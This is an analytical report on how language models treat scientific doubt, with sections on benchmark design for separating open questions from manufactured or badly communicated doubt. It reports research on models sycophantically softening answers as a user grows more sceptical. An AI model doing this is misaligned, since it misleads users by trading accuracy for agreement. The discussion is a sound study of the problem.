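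Asking a model for accuracy doesn't necessarily make its summaries more accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee analysed 4,900 summaries by ten older models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The odds that a summary of an article contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts. When the researchers told models to avoid inaccuracies, broad generalisations became more common in summaries of abstracts.

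### How models respond to a sceptical user

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a habit known as *sycophancy*, so they might give more false balance to someone who sounds doubtful than to someone who asks a neutral question. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this by collecting 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some questions were about established facts, and others contained a myth that the user presented as their own view. Cheon kept each question the same but added remarks that made the user sound neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

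None of the models generally retreated into false balance after one sceptical remark. On climate, Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the scientific consensus with strong sceptics as with neutral users. Qwen used somewhat more of these phrases but softened its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Worried users got almost the same answers as neutral ones, so the models were responding to something specific to the sceptical remarks.

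Llama used more assertive phrases when a sceptic repeated a climate myth, but fewer when the myth was about vaccines. Qwen didn't show this reversal.

Longer conversations also changed the results. Cheon had the user grow more sceptical about climate change over five turns, ending with talk of a conspiracy. Llama's statements of fact became weaker while its corrections of myths became stronger, so its average barely moved. Qwen became less assertive overall, and Mistral, which had ignored a single sceptical remark, became more assertive. A user who keeps expressing doubt might therefore get a clear answer at first and a vague one later without offering any new evidence.

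Cheon mainly counted phrases, because an automated judge that scored answers from 0 to 3 found almost no differences in the single-turn test. A phrase count doesn't measure whether an answer is right. An answer that explains what a vaccine study found could correct a myth better than one that repeats "scientists agree", yet get a lower count. In a direct comparison, an independent judge found Llama's answer to the strong sceptic more assertive than its neutral answer in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

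Cheon also argues that Mistral stayed steady only because it barely detected the scepticism. A simple classifier could identify from the internal activity of Llama and Qwen whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, but it was right only 72% of the time for Mistral. The sceptical messages contained extra words, however, so the classifier may have detected the wording rather than the attitude. To test for a causal effect, Cheon inserted activity from neutral conversations into Llama while it answered sceptics. This restored the neutral behaviour for half the items, but the result wasn't statistically significant, and Cheon calls it only partial evidence.

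It is still unknown whether larger commercial models respond in these ways. The experiment is most useful as a guide to testing them, because a test with one subject and one message would have missed both the vaccine result and the changes over five turns.

Llama's stronger assertions aren't clearly good either. A user's scepticism doesn't change the evidence, so a model should give a sceptic the same probability as anyone else, though the sceptic may need a fuller explanation. If they reply with a study, the model should read it and may have to change its answer. If they only repeat the objection, the model can offer another reason, but it shouldn't become less sure.

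### What the published rules require

Some developers publish rules for how their models should handle such questions, and OpenAI revised its own, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) explains that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

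Most of these rules are defaults that users and companies building on the model can change. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) promised people who use its own products "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" but only encouraged other companies to offer the same. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision left these principles unchanged. A supplement maker's chatbot might therefore be less forthcoming about the evidence than ChatGPT, as long as it stayed within OpenAI's usage policies.

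Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters when someone doubts a scientific claim, because a model told to be objective still has to work out whether the question is open.

Anthropic is more explicit about false balance in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, but says this doesn't justify false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic also recognises that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts.

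In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the models that U.S. federal agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan, to prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". That December the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts.

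In principle, these rules are largely compatible. A model could follow all of them by saying plainly how strong or weak the evidence is. But the rules give little help when people disagree about which sources are reliable, especially when one of those sources is the government.

### When an official statement departs from the research

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy released a review of climate science by five researchers Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen, including Ross McKitrick, a critic of the hockey stick graph. The researchers accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. Wright said he wanted a more thoughtful debate about climate science. The researchers said they had focused on topics that recent assessments had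 played down or left out.

More than 85 climate scientists published a reply of over 400 pages, accusing the five of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. One critic, Zeke Hausfather, said the five had used a chart from a paper he led in 2019 but ignored the paper's main finding, that past climate models had predicted warming well. In September the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group.

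If a user cites this review, a model should separate its claims. The five researchers and their critics agree that people are warming the planet. They disagree about the damage, where the review conflicts with most of the research. Whether to cut emissions quickly also depends on how people weigh costs today against harm later, so the model shouldn't present that as a purely scientific question. The judge's ruling concerns how the department formed the group, but it doesn't make any of the scientific claims false.

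The second case began on 19 November 2025, when the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. It now called this statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change. He acknowledged that large studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had found no link, but said there were still gaps in vaccine safety research.

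The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link. Other critics objected that no study can prove that something has no effect at all. A Danish study of 657,461 children shows why. Children who had received the MMR vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. About 1% of all the children were diagnosed, so even the top of that range would mean only about two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated children. A larger study would narrow the range but never reduce it to a single point, so "not ruled out" would remain literally true however much research anyone did.

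The CDC's narrower point has some basis. Researchers have studied the MMR vaccine more thoroughly than some other infant vaccines. In 2012 an Institute of Medicine committee found too little evidence to judge whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. But in July 2025 another Danish team's study of 1.2 million children found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient in several infant vaccines. A model can tell a parent that good studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and that the evidence is strongest for MMR.

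The research was essentially the same on 20 November as on 18 November, but a model that treated the CDC as the final authority would have changed its answer. This is a realistic risk, because Schuster and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured government sources. The executive order could increase this risk. If a government web page counts as "reliable information", an agency can make the information on a settled question look contradictory by rewriting the page, and any model that follows the order would have to report uncertainty.

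It would be just as bad to teach models to ignore official bodies, whose scientists often examine data nobody else has seen. A model should report the official position with its date, look up the evidence the agency gives for it, and compare this with systematic reviews and with what agencies in other countries say. This procedure would also have helped in March 2020, when WHO said COVID-19 was not airborne. It works under any government, which helps to answer a charge of partisanship.

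Without proof of intent, a model should say only that these two American statements conflict with most of the research, and explain why.

### When to say where a doubt came from

A model should usually explain the evidence about a claim before the claim's origin, the same order in which it should assess them. A user who is first told that an idea came from industry propaganda may reasonably feel accused of falling for it and stop reading.

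Some experimental evidence supports putting facts first. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a follow-up experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or evidence. Doubts about science aren't the same as conspiracy theories, and the researchers instructed the model to persuade, which most people don't want from a chatbot. Still, the result suggests that much of the persuasion comes from evidence, even with people who strongly disagree.

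If the model leaves out a well-documented campaign, users won't know to be wary of the sponsor's next claim and may wonder why they heard this one so often. A sentence about the campaign after the evidence addresses both problems. The model should also discuss where the doubt came from when the user asks, or when the doubt rests on the word of someone who gains from it.

The origin of a doubt is sometimes part of the evidence, such as when a manufacturer did all the research on its own chemical, hid results or secretly wrote a review. The model then has to mention the origin earlier in its answer. Otherwise, the model should leave out unproven suspicions about someone's motives, because the user can't rely on them.

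### Answers to three doubts

The first example is the reader who had seen two conflicting news stories about alcohol and asked, "Scientists keep changing their minds about alcohol, so does anyone really know?" A poor answer would be "Research on alcohol is mixed, with some studies finding risks and others finding benefits." Each half of that sentence is defensible, but the reader would conclude that nobody knows whether alcohol causes cancer. A better answer would be:

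> Yes, drinking alcohol causes several kinds of cancer, including breast, bowel and liver cancer. Scientists are less sure how much risk a small amount adds. News stories can seem to contradict each other because some studies have found that moderate drinkers have lower death rates overall but more breast cancer. Both can be true, and the lower death rates may have causes other than alcohol. Drinking less lowers your risk of these cancers.

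This answer separates the settled question from the open one and explains the apparent contradiction. It doesn't mention the alcohol industry, because the reader's confusion came from news reports and nothing suggests that a company was behind them.

The second example concerns 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH, a compound from the kratom plant that companies sell in concentrated form. In Cato Institute's *AI in Health Care*, a libertarian think tank complains that AI systems present the dangers of 7-OH as settled. The only AI output it describes is a single summary from an unnamed system, and the think tank argues against tighter regulation, so this is weak evidence about how models behave. But the risks of 7-OH are a good example of an open question. Suppose someone asks, "Is 7-OH really stronger than morphine, or is that just scaremongering?" A model could go wrong by repeating that 7-OH is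 a deadly "gas station opioid", or by replying that experts disagree and leaving it there. A better answer would be:

> Nobody knows yet how dangerous concentrated 7-OH is. In older studies of animals and tissue, it was more potent than morphine, meaning a smaller dose had a similar effect. You can't infer from that how likely an overdose is in people, and later research suggests that 7-OH acts on opioid receptors somewhat differently from morphine. Reported deaths have often involved other drugs too, so it's hard to tell what part 7-OH played. None of this shows that it's safe. Dependence is a concern, and combining it with alcohol, sedatives or other opioids could be especially dangerous.

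The user learns which parts are uncertain and why, and still gets advice they can act on. The answer doesn't address the word "scaremongering", because knowing the motives of the people issuing warnings wouldn't help anyone estimate the risk.

For a documented campaign, suppose a user asks, "People say the climate models were always wrong. Did the oil companies make that up?" A poor answer would be "Yes, this is a myth that the fossil fuel industry created to mislead people like you." It contains no evidence, treats everyone who has criticised a climate model as part of a campaign, and talks down to the user. A better answer would be:

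> Past climate models have mostly predicted global warming well. Exxon's own scientists projected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened. Oil companies helped spread doubt. Exxon and Mobil ran advertisements stressing uncertainty while their scientists were acknowledging that people were changing the climate. But not everyone who criticises the models got their doubts from oil companies, and some criticisms are fair. Scientists still can't say exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

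In this case the answer should say where the doubt came from, because the user asked and company records support the account. It gives the evidence first so that a user who distrusts everything written about oil companies can still check the temperatures.

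## Testing whether a model can tell the difference

A model may answer well about alcohol, 7-OH or climate models only because people have written so much about those topics. To find out whether it can judge unfamiliar doubts, developers need a test made up of disputes it hasn't read about, with an answer key they can defend. Researchers have built parts of such a test, but apparently not all of it.

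### Choosing the items

Each test item needs a doubt in a user's words, a date, and evidence people could have read by then. The model answers the questions on the judgement sheet, and the developers convert its answers into one of three labels: open, manufactured or badly communicated. The items should include dissent that turned out to be right as well as the three sources of doubt.

| Group | Example | Right label | What the developers need |
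|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine uncertainty | Whether moderate drinking raises the risk of colorectal cancer | Open | A recent review that reached no firm conclusion |
| Manufactured doubt | The Tobacco Institute's statement of 1961 | Manufactured | Internal documents or a court finding |
| Communication failure | "There's no evidence that compression stockings do anything" | Badly communicated | The original finding and the wording that distorted it |
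| Vindicated dissent | Marshall and Warren's challenge to the acid theory of ulcers | Open, as of 1984 | The evidence of the time and the later result |

If a test case involves manufactured doubt, the packet given to the model has to include the documents that prove intent. Without them, the model should answer "cannot tell" when asked about intent. A few disputes, such as the one over saccharin in 1977, involved both a campaign to spread doubt and a scientific question that was still open, so developers should score the model's answers about the evidence separately from its answers about where the doubt came from.

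Few campaigns to manufacture doubt have been proven, so developers may take many statements from each. If 60 of a test's 100 manufactured doubts came from tobacco companies, a model that recognised only tobacco would still get 60% of them right. Averaging the scores within each campaign first, and then across campaigns, would be fairer. The genuine and manufactured doubts should also be about equally long and calm, because otherwise a model could sort them by length or tone.

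### Labelling them

The people who write the answer key should disagree about some of these subjects. For a chemical, the panel might include a toxicologist from industry, another from a public agency, an epidemiologist and a historian who has worked with company records. Each member should label the items alone and judge the evidence before learning who raised the doubt.

Developers should then report how much better than chance the experts agreed. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

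κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each call half the items open, a quarter manufactured and a quarter badly communicated. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 37.5%, of the items. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.425/0.625, or 0.68.

If the panel is still divided after discussing an item, the item should be labeled "cannot tell". This differs from "open", which means the experts agree that the evidence is inconclusive. Dropping disputed items would make the test too easy, and a majority vote would hide the dispute. Developers can leave these items out of the accuracy figure and check separately whether the model also answers "cannot tell".

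Even a careful answer key will contain mistakes. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds claims on which sources contradict each other, and examined 50 of its roughly 150 errors by hand. In 28 of the 50, the answer key was wrong or out of date. A panel should therefore reread the items on which a strong model disagrees with the key. It should also reread some of the items on which they agree, because otherwise its corrections can only raise the model's score.

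### Keeping out memorised answers

Testing models on little-known disputes is the simplest protection against memorised answers. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous authors, then checked whether models had memorised the chosen books by blanking out 60 obscure names in passages from 16 of them and asking four models to fill in the names. The models got none right in 240 attempts. Developers could do the same with court files about a small industry, although a model that can't recall a name may still have learned how the dispute ended.

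Another option is to remove every item that a model can answer without the packet. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for three of the five groups of claims in their test. Removing items this way can leave the true and false answers unbalanced. Of the 85 remaining claims about atomic nuclei, 77 were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 91%, while the best system they tested scored 52%. Developers who use this method should check the balance of answers afterwards.

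The test should also include invented disputes, which can't be in the training data, and disputes from whole fields that the developers kept out of training. For instance, developers who trained a model on food and medicine might test it on disputes about building materials.

### Three controlled comparisons

A total score doesn't show why a model gave its answers. Developers can learn more about the reasons by changing one thing in a test item and keeping the rest the same.

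The first comparison attributes the same argument to an interested source and a disinterested one. The right result depends on whether the model can check the argument. As in the earlier example, an objection without details should lower the model's belief in harm a lot if it comes from an independent toxicologist, but hardly at all if it comes from the manufacturer. But if the objection is that a study reported 14 tumours when its own data table lists 4, and the packet includes the table, the model should lower its estimate by the same amount whoever noticed the mistake.

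| | Independent toxicologist | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| "I have reviewed the study and it is flawed" | Large fall | Almost no change |
| "The study says 14 tumours, but its table lists 4" | Large fall | The same large fall |

A model that ignores the source in the first row is overlooking an obvious incentive, while one that responds to the source in the second row is judging the argument by where it came from. Developers should repeat the comparison with campaign groups and government agencies, so that a model can't do well just by distrusting companies.

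In the second comparison, the source stays the same and the evidence changes. Suppose a pesticide maker sends four honest studies that found no harm. In the sound version, a public registry in the packet shows that these are the only studies anyone has run. In the unsound version, the registry lists 20 studies, and the other 16 found harm. With the figures used earlier for a lobby group, the model's belief that the pesticide is harmful should fall from 90% to below 2% in the sound version and rise to nearly 100% in the unsound one.

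A model that is sceptical of everything might stay near 90% in both versions, while a gullible one might fall to 2% in both. Each would get one version roughly right, so developers should score the difference between the two answers.

The third comparison shows the model the same dispute at different dates.

| Doubt | Date of the packet | Did the evidence warrant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking may not cause lung cancer | 1947 | Yes |
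| Smoking may not cause lung cancer | 1961 | No |
| Killing bacteria may not cure ulcers | 1984 | Yes |
| Killing bacteria may not cure ulcers | 1994 | No |

The doubts about smoking and about bacteria were both wrong, but honest people could have held either at the earlier date. A model that rejects all four is using what scientists learned later. It would probably also have dismissed Marshall and Warren in 1984, because the textbooks then blamed ulcers on acid.

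### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to run the dated comparison is to tell a modern model to use only what people knew at the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, some about events before the models' training data ended and some about later events. They told the models to ignore everything after 1 January 2023. If that had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well, but the instruction removed only 48% of the gap between them.

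The later questions may simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, had a worse score of 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither had seen.

The instruction removed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models find heavily reported events harder to ignore. If so, tobacco would be one of the worst subjects for this kind of test. Reading the models' reasoning didn't help much. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet they had larger gaps than the others.

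Developers can at least estimate how much hindsight is affecting an answer. They could write a fictional version of the ulcer dispute, with the same evidence but an imaginary disease. If the model gives the bacterial theory a 95% probability in the real version and 55% in the fictional one, hindsight probably accounts for about 40 percentage points. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes a related test of whether a model making economic forecasts obeys an instruction to ignore everything after a given date.

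Another solution is to test the model on disputes that are settled after its release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date because a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. This approach works for scientific questions that a large trial is about to answer, but not for proving intent, since internal documents usually take decades to come out.

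### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date has no later knowledge to remove. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve smaller models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several other model families, including Ranke-4B and ChronoGPT.

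| Models | Cutoff dates | Disputes they could cover |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | None of the best-known campaigns |
| talkie | 1930 | None of the best-known campaigns |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | None of the best-known campaigns |
| StoriesLM | 1900 to 1963 | Smoking and lung cancer |
| ChronoGPT | 1999 to 2024 | The glyphosate review, COVID-19 |
| DatedGPT | 2013 to 2024 | COVID-19 |

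None of these models has a cutoff between 1964 and 1998, the period that includes the disputes over saccharin and ulcers and much of Exxon's climate research. Copyright is a large part of the reason. Underwood and colleagues explain that English text from before 1931 is much easier to obtain.

StoriesLM covers the right years for tobacco, but it has only 110 million parameters and fills in missing words instead of writing answers. Its developer also trained it on newspapers, where the cigarette companies published their "Frank Statement", so the training data for a model dated 1954 might include their side of the argument and very little of the medical research.

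The larger models are also probably too weak to weigh a set of medical trials. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about historical events from before their cutoffs. The best version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. The DatedGPT models score about 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, where guessing would score 25%.

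Some later facts also get into the models. According to Levine and colleagues, talkie has a little knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a library had catalogued a long-running series under its starting year. These leaks are rare, but the models may also contain later knowledge that such questions don't reveal.

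It is also unclear whether a dated model would recognise a good dissenting argument. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports on a model trained on Earth-centred astronomy. The model sometimes produced statements suggesting that the Earth moves, but no coherent reasoning towards a sun-centred system. It had only 110 million parameters, so this result provides little evidence about larger models.

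These models can't yet carry out the dated test on their own, but they may help developers find items that reward hindsight. Yan and colleagues compared models whose training data ended before a set of company news stories with models whose data included later years. The models with later data were generally better at predicting share prices. A similar pair of models could be tested on the COVID-19 items. Developers should have them choose among fixed answers, because Underwood and colleagues found that models trained on old text ranked answers well but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing them.

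### A scoring example

Suppose a test has 100 items with each label, and a model answers as follows.

| Right label | Model says open | Model says manufactured | Model says badly communicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Manufactured | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Badly communicated | 15 | 10 | 75 |

The model gets 240 of the 300 items (80%) right and catches 95% of the manufactured doubts. But it also wrongly labels a quarter of the open questions as manufactured, and open questions may be much more common in real use. Suppose users bring it 2,000 doubts, of which 85% are open, 10% badly communicated and 5% manufactured. The model would correctly label 95 doubts as manufactured and wrongly label 445, so only about 18% of those labels would be right, compared with 73% on the test.

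Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The next table compares this model with a stricter setting and with a model that never labels anything a campaign. The stricter setting, also invented, detects 60% of campaigns, mislabels 1% of open questions as campaigns and never mislabels a communication failure as one.

| Setting | Correct accusations | False accusations | Missed campaigns | Cost if a false accusation is three times as bad | Cost if a missed campaign is three times as bad |
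|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 445 | 5 | 1,340 | 460 |
| Stricter | 60 | 17 | 40 | 91 | 137 |
| Never accuse | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The less serious kind of mistake counts as 1 and the more serious kind as 3. The stricter setting is best in both columns, though it barely beats saying nothing when false accusations are the more serious mistake. The original setting would beat the stricter one only if missing a campaign were more than about 12 times as bad as a false accusation. Developers should choose these weights before they see the results, or they may pick the ones that make their model look best.

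A test with 100 open questions is too small to confirm that the stricter setting works. If a model mislabels 1 of them as manufactured doubt, its true error rate on open questions could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. At that rate, it would mislabel about 92 of the 1,700 open questions instead of 17, and most of the questions it labeled as manufactured doubt would actually be open. Even a model that mislabeled none of 300 open questions could have a true error rate of about 1%. The test therefore needs many more open questions than manufactured doubts.

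Results for vindicated dissent should be reported separately, because the accuracy figure doesn't show which items the false accusations fall on. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 open items the dissenters turned out to be right, and that 15 of the 25 false accusations fall on those items. The false accusation rate would then be 75% for vindicated dissent and 12.5% for the other open items.

### What existing tools leave out

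ConflictScore measures one part of the problem, whether an answer acknowledges that its sources disagree. It splits an answer into claims and checks each one against every source. It reports the share of claims that some sources support and others contradict, and the average share of sources on the contradicting side. If nine sources support a claim and one contradicts it, that claim's share is 1/10. Lower scores are better, and a model can lower its score by qualifying a claim until it fits all the sources.

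When Liu and colleagues asked three models to write reports from contradictory web pages, between 50% and 56% of the claims conflicted with at least one page. Telling the models to be cautious made little difference. Showing a model the conflicts in its first answer and asking it to try again worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from about 85% to 89%.

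ConflictScore's main weakness, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it treats all sources as equally reliable. If a lobby group published a few pages denying that smoking causes lung cancer, a model that stated the link plainly would get a worse score, and it could raise that score by adding false balance. Liu and colleagues tried having one model rate its sources first, but accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. ConflictScore can find a disagreement, but another method is needed to determine whether it comes from conflicting research or from a sponsor.

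Ai and colleagues tested whether systems could find out what specialists have concluded. They took 718 claims from expert-maintained databases about, for example, whether a particular planet exists or whether one protein activates another. A system could answer that the literature supports the claim, that it refutes it, or that the matter is uncertain. But every claim had a definite answer, so "uncertain" never earned credit, and the test can't measure whether a system recognises an open question. It also doesn't deal with sponsors or motives.

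It did show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated a lack of support as evidence against a claim, a mistake that matters for doubts of every kind. The phrase "no evidence that" causes the same confusion in people. When the model received one abstract that experts had linked to a biology claim, it agreed with the specialists 60% of the time. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52%. In both cases, the mistake led the model to call too many claims refuted. A system that searched repeatedly and kept a record of relevant facts agreed with the specialists on 73% of all the claims.

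### One model, two verdicts

Even a well-designed test can mislead if developers test a different version of the model from the one people use. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models from four companies to rate the scientific reliability of three statements from 0 to 100. One presented standard evolutionary theory, another a long-rejected theory of inheritance, and the third a pseudo-scientific argument that people evolved to protect the genetic continuity of their ethnic group. The models rated the first two correctly.

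In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the pseudo-scientific argument an average of 75 through the API, which programmers use, and 5.5 on the website. The website average is misleading because 13 of the 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. After answering 40, the model added a 0, so the zeros may have been a malfunction. In October 2025, an earlier model, Grok 4, gave web users answers from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, its answers ranged from 70 to 75, although its maker, xAI, had announced no new version.

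Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the argument in all 15 web sessions but gave it a score of 25 every time through the API. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response. That may be true when the instructions allow only a number, as theirs did, but in an ordinary conversation a user would learn more from a model that explained what was wrong with the argument.

The study covers only one pseudo-scientific argument, and the models it tested are out of date. But the differences are large enough that developers should test the website or app as well as the API, repeat each question many times, and publish the date and the full spread of answers. They should also retest after every update, including changes to the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot.

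### Who should hold the answer key

People will dispute some labels on political grounds however carefully a panel works, and whoever controls the answer key can decide which public arguments count as manufactured. A government could rewrite the key, as the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. A developer would be grading its own product. Specialists in a field know the evidence best, but they may have pushed out colleagues who disagree, as each side has tried to do in the dispute over endocrine disruptors. An independent body with several funders seems the least bad choice, if it publishes its members' interests, votes and reasons.

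The panel that labels the questions would have to decide whether to admit experts with ties to a sponsor. If one member's objection is enough to change a label to "cannot tell", a sponsor needs only one seat to make a settled question look disputed. But a panel without anyone from industry would lose people who know the products well, and critics could reasonably call it one-sided. A workable rule would admit experts with ties to a sponsor but require every objection to name evidence that the other members can check. The panel could also publish the labels with and without these experts' votes.

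Narrower questions would remove some of the politics. The answer key should leave out questions about what to do, because the answers depend on values. It can include whether a company hid a study, which can be checked against documents, and whether past climate models predicted warming well, which can be checked against temperature records.

When experts genuinely disagree about the right answers, developers can score each model against each side's answer key. Suppose two groups of experts disagree about 30 of 300 items. Model A scores 80% with the first group's key and 78% with the second's, while model B scores 75% and 82%. Anyone calling one model better could fairly do so only by saying whose key they used. If A scored higher with both keys, the disagreement wouldn't affect the ranking.

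Deciding how much of the test to keep secret is harder, because developers can train on published items and outsiders can't check the labels on unpublished ones. Underwood and colleagues released only a sample of their questions for this reason, and they doubt that anyone can keep a test built from historical texts fully secret. The body could publish a third of its items each year, with the votes and reasons, and replace them with new ones. Outsiders also need a way to challenge labels. A key based on WHO's statements in March 2020 would have marked airborne spread of COVID-19 as false and wrongly penalized a model that called the question open.
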